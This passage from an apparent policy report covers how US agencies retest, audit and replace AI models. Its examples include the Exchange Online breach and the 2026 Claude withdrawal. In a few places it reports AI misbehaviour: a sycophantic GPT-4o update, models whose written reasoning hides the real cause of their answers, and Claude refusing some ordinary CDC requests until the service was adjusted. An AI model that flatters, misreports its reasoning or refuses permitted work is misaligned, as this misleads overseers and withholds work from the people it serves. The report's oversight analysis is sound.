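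A seven-day notice might achieve little on its own, as the GPT-4o update shows. If a similar clause had covered ChatGPT, and OpenAI had identified the harmful change on April 27, notice would have been due by May 4. OpenAI had restored the old version about five days before that deadline. An agency notified at the deadline could still have reviewed decisions made with the faulty version, but it would have needed its own monitoring to stop using that version before OpenAI replaced it.

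Requiring 30 days' notice of every change would delay urgent fixes. A vendor that discovers a way to extract private data from its model, for example, should close the gap immediately. Agencies could instead ask for advance notice of planned changes and same-day notice of urgent ones, both sent to a shared inbox that every ordering agency can read.

### How many cases a retest needs

Once an agency knows about a new version, it can run test cases to check whether the error rate has risen. Small increases are hard to detect, but they can cause many wrong decisions. If the old version gets 5 percent of cases wrong and the new one gets 7 percent wrong, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year would make 2,000 more wrong decisions each year.

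The agency has to choose how often it will accept two kinds of mistake. At a significance level of 5 percent, the test will report a difference 5 percent of the time when the two versions are equally accurate. At 80 percent power, it will detect the rise from 5 to 7 percent four times out of five. If each version gets a separate random sample, the number of cases needed for each is approximately:

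n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle part measures random variation in the two samples, and the denominator is the square of the increase. The result is about 2,200 cases per version. Because the increase is squared, detecting an increase half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

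An agency with only 300 cases per version would expect 15 errors from the old version and 21 from the new one. Six extra errors could easily be due to chance, and the test would detect the rise only about 18 percent of the time. If the agency did find 15 and 21 errors, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall of 1.8 percentage points in the error rate to a rise of 5.8. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be a poor reason to approve the update.

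If eight such agencies pooled their cases, they would have 2,400 per version. They would then detect the rise about 83 percent of the time, provided they scored the cases the same way and the update affected all the agencies similarly.

But pooling can hide a fault that affects only one agency. Suppose the new version misreads a form that only the housing agency uses, and that agency's error rate rises from 5 to 12 percent while the other seven stay at 5 percent. The pooled rate rises only to about 5.9 percent. The table shows the chance of detecting each kind of fault.

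| Cases tested | All eight agencies rise to 7% | Only the housing agency rises to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Housing agency's 300 per version | 18% | 87% |
| All agencies' 2,400 per version | 83% | 27% |

The agencies therefore need to examine the results together and separately. Separate tests bring more false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the eight agencies will report a significant difference. An agency that gets such a result should run more cases of the same kind before rejecting the update, unless the errors are serious enough to justify stopping at once.

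The test needs fewer cases if both versions get the same ones, because neither can get an easier sample by luck. Suppose the new version corrects the old one's mistakes on 1 percent of cases but makes new mistakes on 3 percent. The error rate still rises by two points, but about 780 cases are now enough, which three of the agencies could supply between them. An agency that saved the old version's answers can make this comparison even after the vendor has withdrawn that version. But a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, and the more its answers vary, the more cases the agency needs.

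Testing the new model alone would miss faults in other parts of the system, such as the document reader that merged two columns. Reviewers should also read the new mistakes instead of only counting them, because six extra errors that all involve back pay probably have the same cause.

### The cost of staying on an old version

An agency could avoid much of this work by staying on the version it has already tested. That is often sensible for a few weeks, but the old version may be easier to attack if the developer adds its newest defenses only to newer models. The developer will also eventually retire the old version, and an agency that waits until the final month to test the replacement will have little time to fix any problems it finds.

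Old models also make mistakes that newer ones would avoid. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month with a 5 percent error rate. The agency thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the new version would lower the rate to 4 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would raise the rate to 7 percent. Delaying the switch for a month of testing would then lead to about 70 more errors, on average, than switching immediately.

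If the new version is worse, it causes 200 extra errors a month until somebody notices. With a 10 percent chance of this, the expected number of extra errors is 20 a month. Even a perfect test would therefore be worth the month's delay only if a bad update would otherwise go unnoticed for more than about four and a half months. That seems quite possible in the back-pay example, because the agency might hear about the errors only through slow appeals. Staff would probably notice errors sooner in a tool that drafts emails, and those errors would matter less, so a brief check should be enough.

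An agency can reduce the drawbacks of waiting to update by running the new version on live cases without showing its answers to caseworkers. The agency pays for more tokens, but claimants face no new risk while it collects evidence. Agencies could also switch on different dates so that the first could warn the rest, although its claimants shouldn't have to serve as the test for everyone else. Starting with work that doesn't affect anyone's rights would be fairer, even if some faults then appear only later.

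### An update procedure

For the rent program, an update could follow these steps:

1. The integrator pins the model where it can, and lists the parts that the vendor can still change. It saves the prompt, settings, test cases and old answers.
2. The contracting officer who receives a change notice sends it to the program's steward and to GSA the same day. GSA forwards it to every agency it knows to be using that version.
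3. The steward works out which parts of the system will change. The integrator then runs the same cases through the old and new systems, including payslips with back pay and questions that suggest a wrong answer.
4. GSA combines the results from agencies with similar work, and each agency checks its own results by document type.
5. The agency official responsible for the program decides whether to accept the update, using a limit on new errors that the agency set before seeing the results.
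6. The integrator moves a small share of cases to the new version while caseworkers compare its summaries with the original documents. It keeps the old version ready until the new one has handled a full payment cycle, if the retirement date allows.
7. If a fault appears later, the steward identifies the decisions made since the change, and the agency reopens those that the fault could have affected.

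The responsible official should be able to halt the update at any step, without waiting for the vendor to agree on the cause. The steward should have the same power in an emergency. Either can return the program to the old version if it still exists, or have caseworkers read the documents themselves. GSA can suspend use under the common contract if a fault threatens several agencies, but only the vendor can withdraw the update for everyone. GSA should therefore know who at the vendor can authorize that.

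All of these people need deputies who can act outside office hours. OpenAI released its sycophantic update on a Friday, and CrowdStrike released its faulty file at 12:09 a.m. Washington time.

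## Securing the right and the means to audit

The saved prompts, test results and change notices from an update help an auditor only if the auditor can get them. Suppose the housing agency's inspector general wants to know, a year later, why the woman with back pay was refused help with her rent. The inspector general needs legal authority to demand the records, and somebody must have switched on logging and kept the records in a form the office can retrieve. The office also needs staff who can tell from a prompt and a log whether the model, the document reader or the caseworker made the mistake. An audit can fail if any of these is missing.

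### Who may inspect what

| Who | What they can inspect | What is mostly out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering agency | Its own prompts, logs and decisions, and any supplier records its contract promises | The supplier's other records |
| GSA | Vendors' prices and their compliance with the common terms | Other agencies' individual decisions |
| Inspector general | All of its own agency's records, and suppliers' documents by subpoena | Other agencies' records, unless they cooperate |
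| GAO | Records of almost any agency, and many suppliers' records about a contract | Supplier records unrelated to the contract |
| Court | Evidence relevant to the case | Anything the parties don't raise |
| Outside researcher | Published records and public versions of the model | The agency's own setup and confidential files |

An inspector general can subpoena records from a company that has no contract with the agency. The housing agency's inspector general, for example, could demand a developer's error reports if the office needed them to audit the rent program. But most inspectors general can't compel people outside government to testify, and they can't subpoena another federal agency. They have to ask the other agency, which must help as far as is practicable.

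GAO can sue a federal agency that withholds records. Its power over companies is weaker, because it can subpoena only records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see.

A court can order a vendor to produce documents, often under a protective order that keeps them confidential. But when a claimant challenges a single decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the judge usually considers only the record the agency compiled. If the agency never saved the model's summary, the judge may not learn that a model was involved.

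A court can also protect people without making the vendor disclose how its system works. Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to score teachers, who could lose their jobs over low scores. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm made fair treatment impossible, the remedy was to stop the policy and leave the trade secret protected. The district later settled.

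Researchers can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Anyone can test the public version of a model, although the results may differ from what an agency gets with its own prompt and documents.

### Audit clauses and commercial products

Federal law requires most negotiated contracts above a threshold, currently $350,000, to give GAO access to the contractor's records. This access covers only records that directly relate to transactions under the contract, and the contractor doesn't have to create records it wouldn't otherwise keep. The standard clause for negotiated contracts also lets the contracting agency audit costs under some types of contract, such as those that reimburse the contractor's expenses.

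The government buys most AI models as commercial products at fixed prices, and its audit rights under such contracts have long been narrower than under other contracts. The theory is that competition keeps the price reasonable, so officials have less need to examine the seller's costs. The standard commercial terms gave GAO access to records but no right to interview employees, and contractors generally didn't have to impose the audit term on commercial subcontractors. If a reseller holds the contract, GAO may therefore be able to inspect the reseller's invoices but have no contractual right to see the developer's test results. GSA's traditional audit clause for the Schedule also mainly covers financial matters such as overbilling and unpaid fees.

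Even a direct contract with the developer might not give GAO access to many of its records. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court held that GAO's right to examine a drug company's records under fixed-price contracts did not cover research, marketing and other general costs that the company had not charged directly to those contracts. A developer could make the same argument about records of training and testing a model it sells to millions of customers, because that work is not specific to any government order. The argument might be weaker for tests the developer ran because an agency complained.

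An auditor has to check which version of these terms is in the contract. The overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, began in 2025, and agencies have adopted the new text through class deviations. GSA's new rules for commercial products took effect on November 3, 2025. The Department of Commerce (2025) combined its changes to all 53 parts in one deviation and postponed earlier effective dates from December 15, 2025 to January 15, 2026. GSA (2026) also tells its purchasing staff to follow its deviations instead of the codified text of its own regulation. An auditor who looks up a clause in the codified rules may therefore read wording that a new contract doesn't contain. The overhaul did not repeal the statutes that give GAO access, but it can change how a contract implements them.

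Very low prices can also leave an agency without audit rights. An order for Gemini at $0.47 is far below the threshold for GAO access. The audit terms of the much larger Schedule contract should still apply if the agency orders through the Schedule, but an agency that accepts a nearly free product outside the Schedule may have no audit clause unless it asks for one.

The Defense Department's other transaction agreements have their own rule. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must generally include a clause giving GAO access to the records of the company and others that take part in the work. The $200 million agreements with AI companies are well above that amount. But the rule exempts participants that have not given any government body audit access in the previous year, and a senior official can waive it in the public interest. GAO's right also ends three years after the final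 payment. These exceptions help attract companies that have never worked for the government, which are also the ones auditors know least about.

### A shared model and separate watchdogs

Suppose the housing agency's inspector general finds that the model misreads back pay. The office can recommend that the agency correct its prompt and reopen old claims, but it has no authority to examine how a tax agency uses the same model. The tax agency's inspector general may not know to look for the problem. GSA's inspector general can audit how GSA negotiated and managed the contract, but not how the housing agency decides claims. None of the three is responsible for checking whether the developer tests its model properly or whether the same people lose out at several agencies.

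GAO has the widest view of federal agencies' AI use. In 2021, it published a framework for auditing federal AI, with questions about governance, data, performance and monitoring. In July 2025, it reported that generative AI uses at 11 selected agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. A review like this can compare agencies' policies and the problems their officials describe, but GAO did not run the same cases through each agency's system to see whether they made the same errors. Inspectors general don't appear to have published a joint audit of a single general-purpose model.

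Inspectors general have worked together on other shared problems. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which Congress created in 2020, brought together inspectors general whose agencies were distributing relief money. Its analysts combined data from several programs to find suspicious claims. In 2023, they reported that applicants had used more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in pandemic loans and grants. One agency alone would have had difficulty checking those numbers. Congress has since extended the committee to 2034, but the committee's authority covers fraud and misuse of money, not the accuracy of AI.

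Another precedent requires less data sharing. Each year, inspectors general evaluate their own agencies' information security using common measures, and officials can compare the results across government. For a shared model, the inspectors general could agree on a set of test cases, each office could run them at its own agency, and GAO could combine the results. The security measures mostly rate how mature an agency's processes are. An AI version would also have to test the answers directly, because an agency with excellent policies can still misread payslips.

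The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which coordinates these offices, would be the natural organizer because its legal mission covers problems that span agencies. But it may not have the means, since OMB withheld its funding at the start of October 2025 and later released only part of it. The withholding took some inspectors general's websites offline. The president also removed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. An office with an acting head and few technical staff may reasonably put its own agency first.

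### What GSA's clause lets the government test

GSA's new AI clause avoids some of the limits on financial audits because it gives the government the right to test the product. Officials can run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", as Will quotes it. The last phrase is broad enough to cover how a model reads payslips.

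According to Zava, the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for users. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this. An auditor could therefore send 200 payslips with back pay through the housing agency's actual system, including its prompt and document reader, and count the mistakes.

Jenner & Block reported that the June draft allowed unannounced assessments using benchmarks the government had not disclosed in advance, so vendors could not have prepared for them. Neither Will nor Zava mentions a duty in the final version to warn the vendor before an assessment.

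It's less clear who can use the right. GSA's March draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, which would have included every ordering agency. If the final clause works the same way, the housing agency could run its own test, and its inspector general could probably do so as part of the agency. The order should name both to avoid an argument during an investigation. It should also specify who pays for the tokens, since a large test on a usage-based contract could produce a noticeable bill.

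An assessment shows how the system behaves on the day of the test. If the vendor has changed the model since last March, the assessment can't establish what output a caseworker received then, so an auditor of past decisions also needs records.

### What contractors have to document

When a system takes several steps to answer, the clause requires a summary of the steps it recorded. Zava lists intermediate actions, choices of model, retrieved sources and access by human reviewers. The contractor must make the summary available through a documented API, along with an administrative audit trail. In the rent example, the summary might show that the system retrieved an old version of the income rules or sent the payslip to a cheaper model than the one the agency had tested.

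The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to a similar requirement in the June draft because integrators can't force model developers to disclose intermediate steps. The final clause requires the summary only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. If the system lacks a required capability when the government awards the contract, the contractor can develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. These qualifications make the duty more realistic, but they also limit what an agency can obtain if the system keeps few records. An agency that wants to audit the system later should therefore specify in its order what the system must record.

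The contractor must prove that it complies with the clause using records of its due diligence and its subcontractors' attestations, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. When compliance depends on the model's setup, the contractor must also provide the guidance, documentation and technical means to comply. If officials ask about the "unbiased AI principles", it must hand over its testing methods, as Will reported. An attestation is only a company's statement, so an auditor should ask to see some of the evidence behind it.

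The June draft exempted contractors from disclosing proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring. Will's account of the final changes doesn't mention removing this exemption, so it probably survived. Auditors of a benefit decision can usually do without the source code and weights, which would reveal little about one payslip even to an expert. The exemption for trade secrets could cause more trouble, because a vendor might claim it covers system instructions or internal test results, either of which could explain an error.

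A workable compromise is to let auditors inspect such material under a confidentiality agreement without keeping a copy. GAO and inspectors general already handle classified files and tax records, so they should be able to handle a vendor's system prompt.

### What vendors disclose voluntarily

When an agency has no right to inspect a product, it often sends the vendor a questionnaire. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the most widely used, the AI FactSheet. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, mostly state and local governments. The form has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as a system's data, testing and intended use, and more than 300 public organizations have used it.

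In the study by Kuehnert and colleagues, two team members with expertise in AI governance and evaluation reviewed 39 completed FactSheets, some public and some restricted. The team also interviewed 9 people from vendors and 10 from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total, and spent months observing the coalition's work. They did not test the products. Their access let them judge whether an answer contained useful information, but not whether it was true.

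Researchers found that governments wanted the FactSheets for due diligence and risk assessment, while vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The completed forms frequently lacked the detail about design, evaluation and governance that an agency would need to make a decision. The coalition mainly checked whether vendors had answered every question, so each government had to judge the quality of the answers itself.

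Vendors had understandable reasons to withhold information. A FactSheet may be public, so a frank account of a product's weaknesses can help competitors, create legal risk or frighten off buyers who don't know how to interpret it. A vendor that discloses a 6 percent error rate may lose business to one that just calls its product accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore see the form as the start of a conversation, to be followed by questions, tests or an outside evaluation from the agency.

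All nine vendor participants worked for organizations with no more than 200 people. A large developer has more staff to write documentation, but also more lawyers and less reason to answer one city's questions. Federal agencies have more bargaining power than most cities, but they may not have that advantage when they pay only $1.

Kuehnert and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Brauneis and Goodman sent open records requests to 42 US agencies about the algorithms they used. The agencies consistently lacked basic information, such as what data the developers had used to train the systems. So a right to see everything an agency has is not enough if the agency never obtained the information from its vendor.

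### Auditing an employment service without seeing the vendor's system

An auditor can learn a lot from an agency's records even when the vendor keeps its methods secret. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, which matches job seekers with employers. The service's analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist by hand. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing company, and describes the study as the first independent audit to cover such a system from start to finish.

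The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. It split the process into seven stages, from the employer's request to the delivery of the shortlist. It compared groups of candidates by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. A result below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in the US, but this threshold has no legal force in Spain.

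Overall, men's and women's results were statistically indistinguishable. But when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by salary, women's shortlisting rate for mid-salary jobs was 78.6% of men's. To see how both can be true, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are considered for low-paid jobs, and the same numbers for mid-salary jobs.

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
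|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid jobs | 230 | 200 | 1.15 |
| Mid-salary jobs | 110 | 140 | 0.786 |
| All jobs | 340 | 340 | 1.00 |

An auditor who saw only the bottom row would find nothing wrong. The audit also found a ratio of 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55, and pay gaps between men and women in 15 of 20 sectors. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of men's rate, but there were only 285 of them, so that estimate is uncertain. No candidates aged 55 or over appeared, although that age group made up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force. Their complete absence over five years seems more likely to result from a rule or a gap in the data than from thousands of separate choices by analysts.

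Some results improved over time. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have misrepresented the whole period.

TalentClue did not show Barcelona Activa or the auditor how its platform matched and ranked candidates, or whether the company had tested it for fairness. Barcelona Activa had no record of which candidates the platform left out of its results, why analysts chose their search terms, or what happened to candidates after the employer got the shortlist. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, and 24 percent of records did not list a gender. The auditor could find unequal results but, because of these gaps, often couldn't determine whether the platform, the analysts or differences in qualifications had caused them.

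Barcelona Activa could fix several of these gaps without TalentClue's help. It could save each search and its results, and ask analysts to record a short reason for rejecting a candidate. Only TalentClue could explain how its system ranks candidates, but the agency could test the ranking by submitting invented candidates who differ in only one respect.

A legal duty to audit doesn't guarantee that audits are done or published. New York City requires employers to commission annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and colleagues in which only 5 percent of covered employers had posted an audit report, and 96 percent of the published audits showed passing results. Employers with poor results may have withheld them or decided that the law didn't apply.

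### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online

A 2023 breach of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, shows how much can depend on access to a vendor's logs. In May and June, hackers linked to China read mailboxes belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

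The hackers had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft used to create the digital tokens that prove somebody has logged in. With it, they could make their own tokens and enter accounts without a password. The key was for consumer accounts and should not have worked for government email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made the email service accept it.

On June 15, a rule written by the State Department's security team detected unusual access to messages in a log called MailItemsAccessed. The rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft was then able to search its own systems and identify other victims, many of which did not know that anyone was reading their email.

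The department could write that rule because it paid for Microsoft's most expensive government license, G5, which included the log. Customers with cheaper licenses could see some account activity but not which messages someone had opened. The security company Volexity described a client that found no evidence of the intrusion in its own logs, even after Microsoft had warned the client about it. Microsoft had the information such customers needed to investigate but charged extra for it.

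Besides the log, detection required someone at the State Department to think of the rule and someone else to take an ambiguous alert seriously. Other customers with the same license presumably had the log too. But even the State Department could see only that an unfamiliar application was reading its mail. Microsoft had to discover the forged tokens, because no customer could inspect the signing system.

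The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft. The company had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in March 2021. It had stopped replacing such keys by hand after doing so caused an outage, but had not introduced an automatic system or an alert for old keys. The board said Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

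Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that they had probably found it in a file created when a system crashed. Microsoft later found no such file containing the key, but it didn't correct its public account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's cooperation, yet it got a correction that individual customers had not. That is a good argument for having one body investigate a shared supplier on behalf of everyone. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

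Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give customers more logs at no extra charge. The expanded logs became generally available to federal agencies in February 2024, and the standard retention period doubled from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft also moved its signing keys to better-protected hardware, automated their replacement and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board recommended that all cloud providers include basic audit logs in the ordinary price.

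The same principle would suit AI models. An agency shouldn't have to buy a premium license to find out which model version answered a request, when it answered and whether a filter changed the answer. These basic facts take up very little space, though a vendor could reasonably charge for keeping more detailed records for years if they are expensive to store.

### Evidence for one disputed decision

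In the rent case, an auditor should be able to get at least the following.

| Evidence | Who probably has it | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| The payslip, and the text that the document reader extracted from it | Agency and integrator | Did the model receive the right figures? |
| The full request, including the prompt, program rules and settings | Integrator | Had anyone told the model how to treat back pay? |
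| The model version, and the system instructions and filters in use at the time | Cloud host or developer | Which system produced the summary? |
| The complete answer, and a log of any other tools the system used | Integrator | What did the caseworker see? |
| The caseworker's notes, and a record of which documents they opened | Agency | Did anyone check the payslip? |
| The agency's test results and approval, and any warnings about the model | Agency and GSA | Did officials know about the weakness? |
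| A way to run the case again | Integrator and developer | Does the same mistake recur? |

No single organization has everything on this list, so the agency should arrange for one retrieval number to link all the records of a request. If the vendor considers its system instructions secret, it can keep dated copies for auditors to inspect and put a version number in the agency's log. Auditors would then at least know whether the instructions had changed between two decisions.

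An auditor should run a case several times, because a model's answers vary and a single run may miss an error. If the model misreads a payslip 30 percent of the time, one rerun has a 70 percent chance of looking correct, while the chance that ten reruns all look correct is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The auditor should also change one detail at a time, such as removing back pay from the payslip, to see what affects the answer. If the developer has retired the version that handled the case, a rerun on its successor can suggest a cause but can't prove what happened.

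A model's explanation of its answer may leave out the real cause. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers in up to 36 percent of cases. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the order and instead justified whichever answer the model had picked. GSA similarly warns in its clause that the summary of recorded steps is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

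An auditor could still use such explanations to decide what to test next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model in the study, the model's explanation of its answer helped to predict what it would do when the facts changed. If the model attributes the refusal to a high monthly income, the auditor can lower the income and run the case again. But the agency shouldn't offer the explanation to a claimant or a judge as proof of what caused the error.

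The records also have to last long enough for appeals, since a log kept for 180 days could expire before a slow appeal reaches a hearing. When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the contractor to delete government data permanently, including backups and caches, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but it could destroy the evidence they need. Before closing a contract, the agency should export the records of any decision that somebody can still challenge, and tell the contractor in writing to keep any of those records the agency can't export.

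These files contain payslips, medical details and other sensitive information, so the agency should restrict access to them and delete them once the deadlines for appeals and audits have passed. It could keep the full set only for high-impact uses. If a claimant disputes a high-impact decision and the agency can't produce the records, it should decide the claim again from the original documents, without the model.

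## Planning for the model's withdrawal or failure

An agency can suddenly lose access to a model even if it has tested and audited the model carefully. In early 2026, civilian agencies across the US government lost access to Claude for about five weeks because of a dispute between its developer, Anthropic, and the Defense Department.

### The order to stop using Claude

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use the model "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop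 those too, and Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. In the same post, he gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

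GSA removed Claude from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule the same day. It also ended Anthropic's OneGov deal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026).

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the orders while the case continued. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), she wrote that if the government was worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) took effect a week later and left the department free to choose another supplier. On April 3, GSA (2026) announced that it was restoring Claude. The new OneGov agreement followed in October.

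### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

Hegseth argued that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. News reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

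Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic says it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the department's systems, and the government offered no evidence to rebut this. Government lawyers later focused on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. Civilian agencies are often more exposed because many use a commercial service that the vendor can change. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. An agency can therefore lose the use of a model for one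 task while the model still works for everything else.

### Where the litigation stands

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and permanently barred the government from enforcing the ban. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism without giving it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

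But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a broader 2018 law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. The majority held that the law covers a company even if it restricts its product for honorable reasons. It accepted that Anthropic had no "kill switch", but reasoned that the department would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would shape how they behaved. The judges also found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

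Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required intentional deception or subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being labeled a security threat. An agency therefore can't assume that its fallback vendor will avoid a similar dispute.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree. For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply, while civilian agencies can buy it. A contractor that serves both may need to maintain two versions of its product.

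### How agencies coped

The table compares what six agencies did in the first days, based mostly on FedScoop's reporting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but it had its own AI assistant, Elsa.

| Agency | How it used Claude | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | About 100 engineers wrote code with it | Moved them to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and began testing Grok |
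| State | One of several models in StateChat, which thousands of staff use | Removed Claude and kept the chatbot |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one still planned, with no other model listed | Began reviewing its systems and promised to meet the six-month deadline |
| HHS | Available to all staff since December | Switched off access, then waited for federal guidance |
| FDA | One of the models in Elsa | Made Gemini the main model |
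| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for summaries, drafting and decision support | Stopped at once and expected no effect on its work |

Agencies that already had another model could switch quickly. A source at the State Department told FedScoop that the order had validated the decision to build StateChat on several models. The department moved to ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. The HHS press secretary confirmed in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* that staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini.

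Only days after the order, a Treasury spokesman said the department's move had "proceeded easily". That was too early to know about problems that take longer to appear. Programmers can often run their code to see whether it works, so they may notice a weaker model sooner than caseworkers who read its summaries.

The switch was harder for organizations that had built products or projects around Claude. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Trade associations told the court that contractors had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. NOTUS quoted someone who feared that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts".

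### Whether agencies retested the replacements

None of these agencies appears to have published a test comparing Claude with its replacement on the same work. The FDA's switch is probably the most important to check, because its staff use Elsa to help review medical products. According to Regulatory Focus (2025), the FDA's commissioner quoted one reviewer who said a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. If a tool saves that much time, reviewers may have little reason to repeat the work by hand, and a new model's mistakes could go unnoticed.

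Gemini was already available in Elsa when the order came, so the FDA may have tested it earlier. But lawyers writing in Clinical Leader (2026) expected the forced change to be "faster, less methodical, and less transparent" than a planned one. A second column, *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026), also described little transparency. According to Hogan Lovells, when the FDA released a new version of Elsa in May, it said that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and outputs. Such checks may catch individual errors, but they don't establish whether Gemini makes more errors than Claude did, or different ones.

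OMB's rules require agencies to test a high-impact use of AI before deploying it. An agency that puts a new model into an existing application should repeat those tests, but it won't have time if it is ordered to stop using the old model immediately. If it has no tested replacement, it should return the work to staff until it has one.

### A dispute that spread to every agency

The Defense Department could keep using Claude for up to 180 days while it moved to other suppliers. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management, which had no part in the dispute, switched Claude off on the first day.

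The six-month phase-out might have given civilian agencies time to plan, but they had good reason to hurry. The President had attacked the company in his post, and an agency head who kept using Claude could have looked disloyal. State Department staff received internal instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". GSA also removed Claude from USAi, so every agency that got it there lost the choice of when to stop using it.

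Before the order took effect, nobody seems to have asked agencies which functions would suffer. Government lawyers later described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional tools. That description may be fair for an assistant that drafts emails, but it's less convincing for a tool that helps analysts investigate security incidents, as Claude did at VA.

A fast, central shutdown would sometimes be right. If a model were leaking tax records, GSA should remove it everywhere within minutes and deal with delays afterward. The Claude order, however, came from a disagreement over contract terms, and Lin found no evidence that it averted any specific risk to national security. A withdrawal order should therefore state whether the problem is a danger in the model or a dispute with its vendor. In a dispute, each agency could compare the harm of stopping with the harm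 of continuing, then choose its own date within a common deadline.

### Outages, business failures and retirements

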